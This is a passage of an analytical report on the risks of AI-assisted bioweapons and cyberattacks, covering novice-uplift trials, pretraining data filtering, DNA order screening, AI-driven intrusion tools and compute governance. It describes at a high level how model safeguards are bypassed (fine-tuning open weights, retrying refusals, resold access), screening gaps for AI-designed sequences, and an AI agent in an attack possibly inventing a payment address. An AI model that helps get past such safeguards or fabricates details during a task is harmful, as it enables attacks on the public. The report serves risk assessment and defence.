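| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners, as experts are known to do. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the gap could also be partly noise.

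The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent.

The forecasters also gave estimates for hypothetical results. If a repeat of the trial found that half the novices completed the core tasks instead of 5 percent, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 1.3 percent rather than 0.3 percent. A tenfold increase in laboratory success would raise the estimated risk roughly fourfold, so the forecasters evidently considered laboratory work an important barrier, but one among several.

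### Where the novices went wrong

Many participants in the trial failed before manual skill became a factor, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). For the paper, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. They were checking whether a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, which would fit the trial's low success rates.

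The DNA task begins with deciding which pieces to join and by what method, which a person can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, according to their notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. Because only 12 went on to succeed, poor laboratory technique seemed to explain most of the failures. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct.

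That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 failed at the design stage and 17 at the hands-on stage.

If the models had given all 31 people the right design, and these people had then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. It also covers only one of the three tasks, and most people in both groups failed to produce the virus. Even so, choosing the wrong design, a purely intellectual mistake, accounts for a good part of a result that many readers took as evidence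 of the importance of manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Better answers would help most at the point where more than half of the people who tried the task went wrong.

The trial's easier tasks also fit poorly with the idea that laboratory skill is a single large barrier. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by sight whether the cells are healthy, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. More than half the novices managed it with only the internet, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges their earlier assumptions about tacit knowledge.

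Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a procedure correctly and recognize its common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt it to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so the easier skills are common.

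The trial fits that ordering reasonably well. After eight weeks of half days, most participants could handle liquids accurately and grow cells, but most could not do anything harder. The remaining disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project requires. Jia and colleagues say the simplest path requires only foundational ones. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* argues that people underestimate the expertise needed to integrate the stages. The Active Site trial can't resolve this, because its participants never had to run a whole project.

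### Newer models and automated laboratories

The reanalysis shows that some of the novices lacked correct information, which is what has been improving fastest. This makes it hard to maintain that no amount of good advice could replace practice. If that were true, the null result from 2025 would be evidence about later models too.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much LLMs help novices with biology tasks that involve no laboratory work. They gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Novices with LLMs outscored human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were often not getting the best answers the models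 could give. About 90 percent of the novices with LLMs reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

One exception in that study was a long virology problem, on which the AI group did no better than the others. Every participant had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, a task the models would have helped with.

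As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with that year's models, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe such studies as still to come. The nearest evidence comes from a written test. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had modified a published procedure for their own experiments, and asked nine models to make the same changes. Jia and colleagues say a person takes months to years to learn this kind of adaptation. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 percent of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. Models with these scores could still give plenty of bad advice, but their written help now extends well beyond beginner-level work.

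The forecasters expected slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that the AI group's success rate would be 7 percent in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis. Parry and colleagues also note that AI scores on written tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Besides better advice, machines that do the handwork could substitute for laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and direct the instruments that carry it out. The experiment still requires skill, but the person requesting it need not have it. For now the substitution is partial, because people built and configured the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with several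 equipment failures. The demonstrations covered only DNA and RNA, without living cells, and Turner notes that the work does not establish that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system. However, the owner of an automated laboratory can screen experiments before they run and keep records of who ordered them, a control that nobody has over work a person does by hand.

### People who already have the skill

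All of this concerns novices. Someone trained in the relevant techniques already meets the skill condition, so even the most reassuring findings about novices don't apply to them.

AI can still help such people with whatever they lack. Suppose someone has a 90 percent chance of passing three of the four steps in the earlier example but only a 10 percent chance of passing the last. If AI raises the weak step to 90 percent, the overall chance of success rises from about 7 percent to 66 percent. The same help on one step takes a complete novice from 0.01 percent to 0.09 percent. Both chances rise ninefold, but only the partly trained person becomes likely to succeed. Helping a thousand novices in this way would add slightly more expected successes than helping that one person, so which group adds more risk depends on how many partly trained people want to do harm, which nobody knows.

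There is less evidence on experts, and it comes from written plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The test found no statistically significant effect, though the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates who had AI earned 64 percent of the available points for their plans, against 37 percent for those with only the internet, but evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. If these results are representative, models began to help trained people substantially between the two tests.

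No comparable trial seems to have tested trained people in the laboratory. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR, stresses that it directly addressed only one threat model, a novice who can't do laboratory work without AI. Studies of expert teams would be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is hard to define, but the author wants researchers to start piloting them now.

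Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Cassidy Nelson, who developed the risk chain model with Sandberg, and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They say that AI companies focus too heavily on a lone terrorist with a virus, which leaves terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined." ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that also distinguishes lone attackers from states. According to the analysts, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state program can hire its own biologists and build its own laboratories. They conclude that other governments mostly have to deter such a program because they can't block it.

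## Withholding dangerous knowledge and screening DNA orders

An attacker might also need two things that, unlike laboratory skill, companies control. AI developers can leave dangerous biology out of the text their models learn from, and DNA manufacturers can refuse orders for dangerous DNA.

### How a training filter works

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across hundreds of millions of documents, and it picks up virology in the process. Developers usually respond by training the model afterward to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model. These safeguards are fragile in open-weight models, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download and change. A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo the safeguards. Filtering removes the dangerous text before training, so the model never learns it.

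O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another AI model had extracted from scientific papers on dangerous topics. In tests, this stage caught about 98 percent of the dangerous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The second stage uses a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples, to examine the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

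O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, a small number by current standards. Their strict filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version used the classifier in a shorter final phase of training that contained more scientific text. They measured the effect with questions about biology that is close to weapons knowledge but harmless in itself, excluding those that other models could answer without seeing the question.

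| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topics, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous topics, without seeing the other answers | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the multiple-choice test, so filtering removed close to half of the model's advantage over guessing. On the harder version, filtering removed essentially all of that advantage. It hardly changed the model's general ability.

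### Retraining and information in the prompt

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this for up to 10,000 training steps, on about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted the retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text was enough to undo one of those methods, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

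Retraining a filtered model remains inexpensive even when the model withstands more of it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the bottleneck. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to require rarer expertise.

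Filtering also does little if the information arrives in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

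O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little if a person can find the text and read it themselves. The virology problem offers some support for this, since AI did not help novices who already had the key paper. But many novices in the Active Site trial chose the wrong design despite having access to the whole internet, so a model that can explain and apply a paper might help someone who could not use the paper without help.

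A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by training a filtered model and giving only trusted biologists access to a database of the missing material.

### Stronger filters in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, since an otherwise harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models of most concern are far larger than these.

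Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered-out documents. Retraining a model with about a billion parameters to match an unfiltered one on medical papers then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. That was still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the model's original training.

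Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release them with open weights, and some already leave out viral data as a precaution. As the models grew larger, those trained without viral proteins improved only about 36 percent as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

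The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. For now, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models needed examples from a viral family to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalize from other families.

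### Other sources of the knowledge

Even a perfect filter would remove the knowledge from only one model. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues treated as dangerous came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so much of the same material is available without a model. A group that recruits a human expert can also get it from them, and has less need of a chatbot. Brent and McKelvey argue that existing AI models can already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon.

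Developers use the existence of other models to justify releasing their own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls its model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing its model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk because the model did no better than comparable open models on biology and chemistry tests.

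If those judgments are right, filtering either model alone would have achieved very little. Developers of capable open-weight models would all have to adopt the filter, and nobody can require that worldwide or recall the unfiltered copies people have already downloaded. But those copies will matter less as they fall behind newer models, so a filter that every developer adopted could still deny attackers the help of later, more capable models.

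A given model's knowledge is therefore necessary only for an attacker who lacks that knowledge and can't get it elsewhere. This may describe some novices, but not a trained virologist.

### What DNA providers check

Synthetic DNA is a physical input, so a person can't get it by reading a paper. Companies make it to order from a sequence the customer sends, and some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop devices. Providers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. The sequence check mostly compares the order with a list of known dangerous sequences, according to ScholarPeer. The customer check is meant to establish whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

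Screening coverage is incomplete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It calls these goals "victory conditions", which suggests that the industry is still some way short of them.

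Reaching 80 percent would leave up to a fifth of companies without full screening. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to keep bad actors from easily telling which companies might let an order through. That uncertainty could discourage someone who fears exposure, even before every company screens. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

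Screening in the United States began as a voluntary industry practice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a shift toward executive action and legislation, supported by both parties and by companies that want the requirements written into law. Newsroom America listed a new federal screening policy in its technology news for November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to act to cover everyone else. Legislative text for this already exists.

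A rule for federal grantees can make screening more common, because companies that want grantees' business have a reason to comply. But it does not require companies to screen private customers without federal money. Foreign providers raise a similar problem. Hopkins discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that requiring screening for access to the American market could spread it abroad without a treaty.

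CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists are a poor defense against new sequences. In a published test, screening tools did not reliably catch some AI-designed variants. The Microsoft researchers who ran the test then fixed the problem, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that one outside expert, Endy, was not convinced the fix would be enough. He and his colleagues consider it an open question whether it is easier to design a new harmful function with AI than to detect one with AI.

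The test shows that providers can repair a gap once somebody finds it, so screening requires continual maintenance, much as the controls on drug ingredients did. But a workaround is less likely to spread than a new way of making methamphetamine, because few people want a biological weapon and those who do have strong reasons for secrecy.

### Which attackers each measure can stop

The Soviet Union ran what CNAS (2024) calls a "shockingly large" biological weapons program before chatbots or today's DNA synthesis industry existed. Some pathways to a biological weapon therefore require neither an AI model's knowledge nor DNA from a commercial provider, though a particular attacker may still need one or both.

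If an attacker needs synthetic DNA and cannot make it, their fault tree contains the condition "a company fills the order", and a company can close the pathway by refusing. A state can either buy the DNA or make it, so its tree has an OR gate in the same place. Screening stops the state from buying the DNA but not from making it, so it removes a necessary condition only for the first attacker. Whether a condition is removable therefore depends on whom it is supposed to stop, as well as on who is trying to block it.

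The two measures also stop different people. Filtering can hinder a novice who depends on a filtered model, but not a biologist who already knows the material. Screening can stop that biologist too, if they work alone and have to order the DNA, but a state program can get around both measures.

A RAND policy analysis from August 2026 sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose AI and biology research is close to America's. It covers only disasters about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. According to ScholarPeer, ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while the opposite is true of states. RAND therefore proposes nine overlapping measures. Several would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding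 against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, says that AI has luckily not yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds".

There is some direct evidence that states get past controls on AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic linked such research to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". It did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, and the same research can serve defensive purposes. Even so, these users had got past the controls of a company that can monitor its service and close accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

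The value of a measure that stops only weaker attackers depends on how much of the risk comes from them. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 untrained people and one trained group, a measure might stop all the untrained people but have no effect on the group. If an attack takes four steps, this measure cuts expected successes by 13 percent, from 0.76 to 0.66. If AI has made two of those steps trivial, it cuts them by 93 percent, from 10.81 to 0.81. Measures that work only against novices therefore become much more valuable as AI makes novices more capable, provided the measures keep working.

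Biological weapons' drawbacks help to restrain states, as does deterrence. CNAS judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. The Belfer Center, however, warns that deterrence is increasingly insufficient, whether it relies on threatening punishment or on denying attackers success. It also warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities that only state programs used to have. If that continues, some small groups will acquire the alternatives that now make states hard to block, and screening DNA orders will no longer be enough to stop them.

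## Cyberattacks with AI tools

Hackers don't need a laboratory or have to order DNA, so they don't face the barriers that stop some biological attackers. But their targets control the computers they want to get into, and can fix many of the weaknesses that would let anyone in.

### The kill chain

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2010), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense company Lockheed Martin described an intrusion as a chain of seven stages. They borrowed the name "kill chain" from the US military, which uses it for the steps from finding a target to striking it. They focused mainly on well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets.

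1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses and studies a target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares malicious software.
3. Delivery: the software reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: the software runs, usually because of a flaw in another program or a person's mistake.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel to direct the foothold from outside.
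7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other computers.

In fault-tree terms, this is an AND gate with seven inputs. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", and that attackers therefore have no built-in advantage over defenders.

That holds for a single attempt, but attackers can retry. Suppose a defense stops 99 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. Retrying is much less useful against a flaw that the defender has fixed, because every attempt then fails for the same reason.

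Hutchins and colleagues have a different answer to retrying. They argue that defenders learn from each attempt, and illustrate this with three attempts by one group. In December the defenders block delivery and discover a flaw they hadn't known about. In March the group gets around the earlier defenses with a new means of delivery, but it exploits the same flaw, which the defenders now know about. By the third attempt, in June, the defenders have protections at several stages. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, which lets defenders recognize them when they try again.

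Microsoft notes that attackers can also skip stages of the chain. In 2017 the researcher Paul Pols developed an alternative model with 18 stages, and case studies for it showed that attackers who bypass a stage may also bypass the defenses there.

Attackers can also get in by exploiting vulnerabilities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a Verizon report in which exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20 to 31 percent of breaches in a year, overtaking stolen credentials as the most common way in. An organization that protects only its passwords therefore leaves a common route open, though we can't tell from these shares whether any attackers switched methods.

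The security writer Rick Howard still defends the model in *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead* (2026). Howard points out that experienced groups take 20 to 60 steps in a campaign, so an attacker who gets around the defense at step 29 still has to get past the defenses at later steps. Howard also estimates that only 1,000 to 1,500 distinct campaigns are under way at any time, because groups repeat what works on many victims. Defending against all of them has been too expensive for most organizations, but Howard, who advises a company in this field, hopes AI will make it affordable.

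### The stages AI could make cheaper

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the same seven stages to work out where AI would help attackers most. The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack to study. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative demands of each stage.

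AI helps attackers more when it speeds up the bottleneck in an attack. In a hypothetical attack that takes a skilled team 30 days, one stage takes 18 days and the other six take two each. If AI made one of the short stages instantaneous, the team would save two days. If it cut the long stage to two days, the team would save 16. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues call the main danger "cost collapse". Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has helped limit advanced attacks to well-funded groups. If AI does that work cheaply, many more groups can afford advanced attacks.

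They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 hacking challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. It solved six of the ten in the two easiest categories but only five of the 40 harder ones, for a total of 11. Its success rate also varied considerably by skill.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
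| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The model often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues concluded that AI mostly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough capabilities. They also thought other evaluators had focused too much on exploitation and neglected stages such as reconnaissance and evasion.

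The scores are now out of date, especially the one for exploitation. In tests by the security firm XBOW, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40 percent of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent (Johnson, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026). On December 1, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the country's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in that test for the models to find.

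### The attacks of autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), NCSC officials Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Attackers were using software that directs an AI model through an intrusion. Its developers had intended it for security teams, to test their own organizations' defenses by attacking them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems, far short of a catastrophe.

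One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI warned in November that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The FBI did not say who was responsible or which agencies the attackers had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

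The NCSC did not see attackers exploit any new weaknesses. According to Martin, the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. This fits DeepMind's 2025 conclusion about speed and scale. DeepMind's result on evasion fits less well, because the attacks were easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

Speed and scale may still change who can attack. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including one in which a group of Chinese undergraduates produced software for exploiting vulnerabilities. Such techniques may be new to a small group even if states already know them. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. People still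 choose the targets and supervise the attacks, but they don't always need to contribute much skill. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

Some early users made mistakes that a professional criminal would probably have avoided. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an AI-run attack using ransomware, which locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment to release it. The AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the payment, and the attack locked the data in a way that made recovery impossible. Errors like these can make an attack unprofitable and still harm the victim.

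The NCSC found that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. This supports the claim that a defender can break the attack chain, but not that fixing any one weakness is enough. The flaw an attacker used may have been necessary only *post factum*, in Mackie's sense. If the victim had fixed only that flaw, a tool that searches everything might have found another. Preventing the attack would then have required fixing every weakness the tool could find and use, or stopping the attacker at a later stage.

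Hutchins and colleagues' argument about reuse has also weakened. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognize a group by its tools. One would expect this if AI has made custom software easier to make. However, many attackers now use the same few tools to direct AI models, and these tools leave traces that defenders can learn to recognize.

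### Many models, but one target at a time

Leaving out the later stages of the chain, the conditions for an AI-assisted breach look roughly like this:

Breach = (open model or resold access or the attacker's own account) and (a weakness the attacker can reach)

The first bracket is an OR gate, so blocking one source of AI leaves the others. An AI company can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can turn to a reseller or an open model. Even the best refusals from one model don't affect an attacker who uses another. Eric Loui, the CrowdStrike analyst, said that many attackers use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can try again in a new session, so the arithmetic of retrying applies to safeguards too.

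Cheaper substitutes for the leading models have improved quickly. XBOW found that a group of them, some open and some closed, could complete moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier. Each run also costs less, so an attacker can afford more of them. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with enough time the cheaper models could overtake the leading ones. It would therefore be hard to say that any one model meets Meta's test of whether it "uniquely enables" such an attack.

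The tools that direct the models have substitutes as well. Artex, the one attracting the most attention this autumn, came out in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 installations visible on the internet, of which 7,596 (90 percent) first appeared after that date. Some of these installations belong to researchers and security teams. The count can't show whether Artex would have spread faster if it had stayed on GitHub, but removing it didn't stop people from getting it. The NCSC names five other tools of the same kind.

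However, free models are probably not full substitutes for the best ones, since attackers would have little reason to pay a reseller if free models were always as good. Restricting the best models may therefore still raise attackers' costs, which would be a partial block, like halving A in the small fault tree.

The second bracket is different because it covers something the victim can change. If an organization has no weakness the attacker can reach, it doesn't matter which model the attacker has. So a reachable weakness is necessary for every pathway in this simplified tree, and the organization can often remove it. Experts interviewed in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) also expect established security controls to contain much of the threat from AI agents. Even the leading companies' models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer mostly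 got in by basic means.

An organization that fixes its weaknesses protects mainly itself. If 95 percent of 10,000 vulnerable organizations do so, 500 remain, and a cheap tool can search for all of them. A criminal who will accept any paying victim can attack one of those instead. A software maker can help many organizations at once by issuing a patch (a correction to a program), but somebody still has to install it on each system.

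How much those 500 matter depends on how many organizations must fail to cause a catastrophe. Protecting most organizations could prevent a catastrophe that requires thousands of them to fail together, but even 99.9 percent coverage might not be enough if the failure of one poorly defended power company would cause it.

### If AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

So far, the attacks the NCSC has described have used known weaknesses, most of which system owners could still fix. But AI is uncovering new weaknesses much faster. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching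 rise in exploitation.

The average number of flaws open at once is the number found per day multiplied by the number of days each stays open. If people find 52 serious flaws a year in an organization's software and each takes a week to fix, about one is open at any time on average. If they find flaws ten times as often, about ten are open at once, and the organization would have to fix each in about 17 hours to get back to one. This helps explain why the NCSC now advises organizations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. If an organization takes an unnecessary system offline, it no longer has to patch that system so quickly.

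Patching faster is risky because a hurried fix can break something else. Recent outages in the United States appear to be partly the result of widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. Attackers don't need to keep their victims' systems running. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

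The backlog of unfixed flaws may eventually shrink. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush. Many of the flaws AI is finding have accumulated over decades, and each needs fixing only once on each system. But programmers keep writing new software, so the backlog will shrink only if people fix flaws faster than programmers add them.

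If an attacker finds a flaw first, no patch exists yet, so the defender can't remove the flaw by patching it. The later stages of the kill chain then matter more. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that an unknown flaw is of little use to an intruder whose next steps the defender can recognize and block.

Limiting access to the strongest models could also be more useful here than it was against the autumn's attacks. In an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, AI agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266. The second group used about four times as many tokens, and few attackers could easily get or afford such a system today. If defenders get it first, they can find and fix many flaws before cheaper models can find them. XBOW's results suggest that this lead might last only months, so its value depends on how many organizations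 install the patches in that time.

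## Computing power as a condition shared by many pathways

A chatbot that advises a novice on laboratory work and a future system that escapes its developers' control would both run on computer chips. Computing power, usually called compute, is therefore the most popular candidate for a condition that otherwise separate pathways share. Even the unforeseen kinds of seed AI that Barrett and Baum cover with catch-all branches would presumably need hardware.

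Compute also looks unusually easy to block, for reasons given in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). Large-scale AI is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. They can also keep a physical chip away from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a trained model. A few companies dominate several steps in chip production, so a government that controls what those companies sell can influence who builds advanced AI.

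### Training a model and running it

Developers need compute to train models, and they and their customers need it to run them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running a model takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and each copy then generates 50 tokens a second continuously.

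| Use | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Running 38,000 copies for a year | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Running one copy for a year | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |

Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, so the real number of copies would be lower. Still, a company that can train a model can generally run thousands of copies of it. Someone who wants only one copy needs very little hardware by comparison.

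A limit on training compute therefore matters most for pathways that require a more capable system than any that exists today, as many accounts of loss of control do. Chin's scenario in which AI displaces human labor would also require a great many chips to run the copies of the AI. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to break into one company needs neither a training run nor thousands of copies, only a few chips, and no government could realistically deny those to everyone.

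The claim that many pathways share a removable condition holds only for *large amounts* of compute, and the amount required for a given AI capability has been falling every year. Physics sets a minimum for the fissile material in a bomb, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute behind a given AI capability.

### Four years of chip controls

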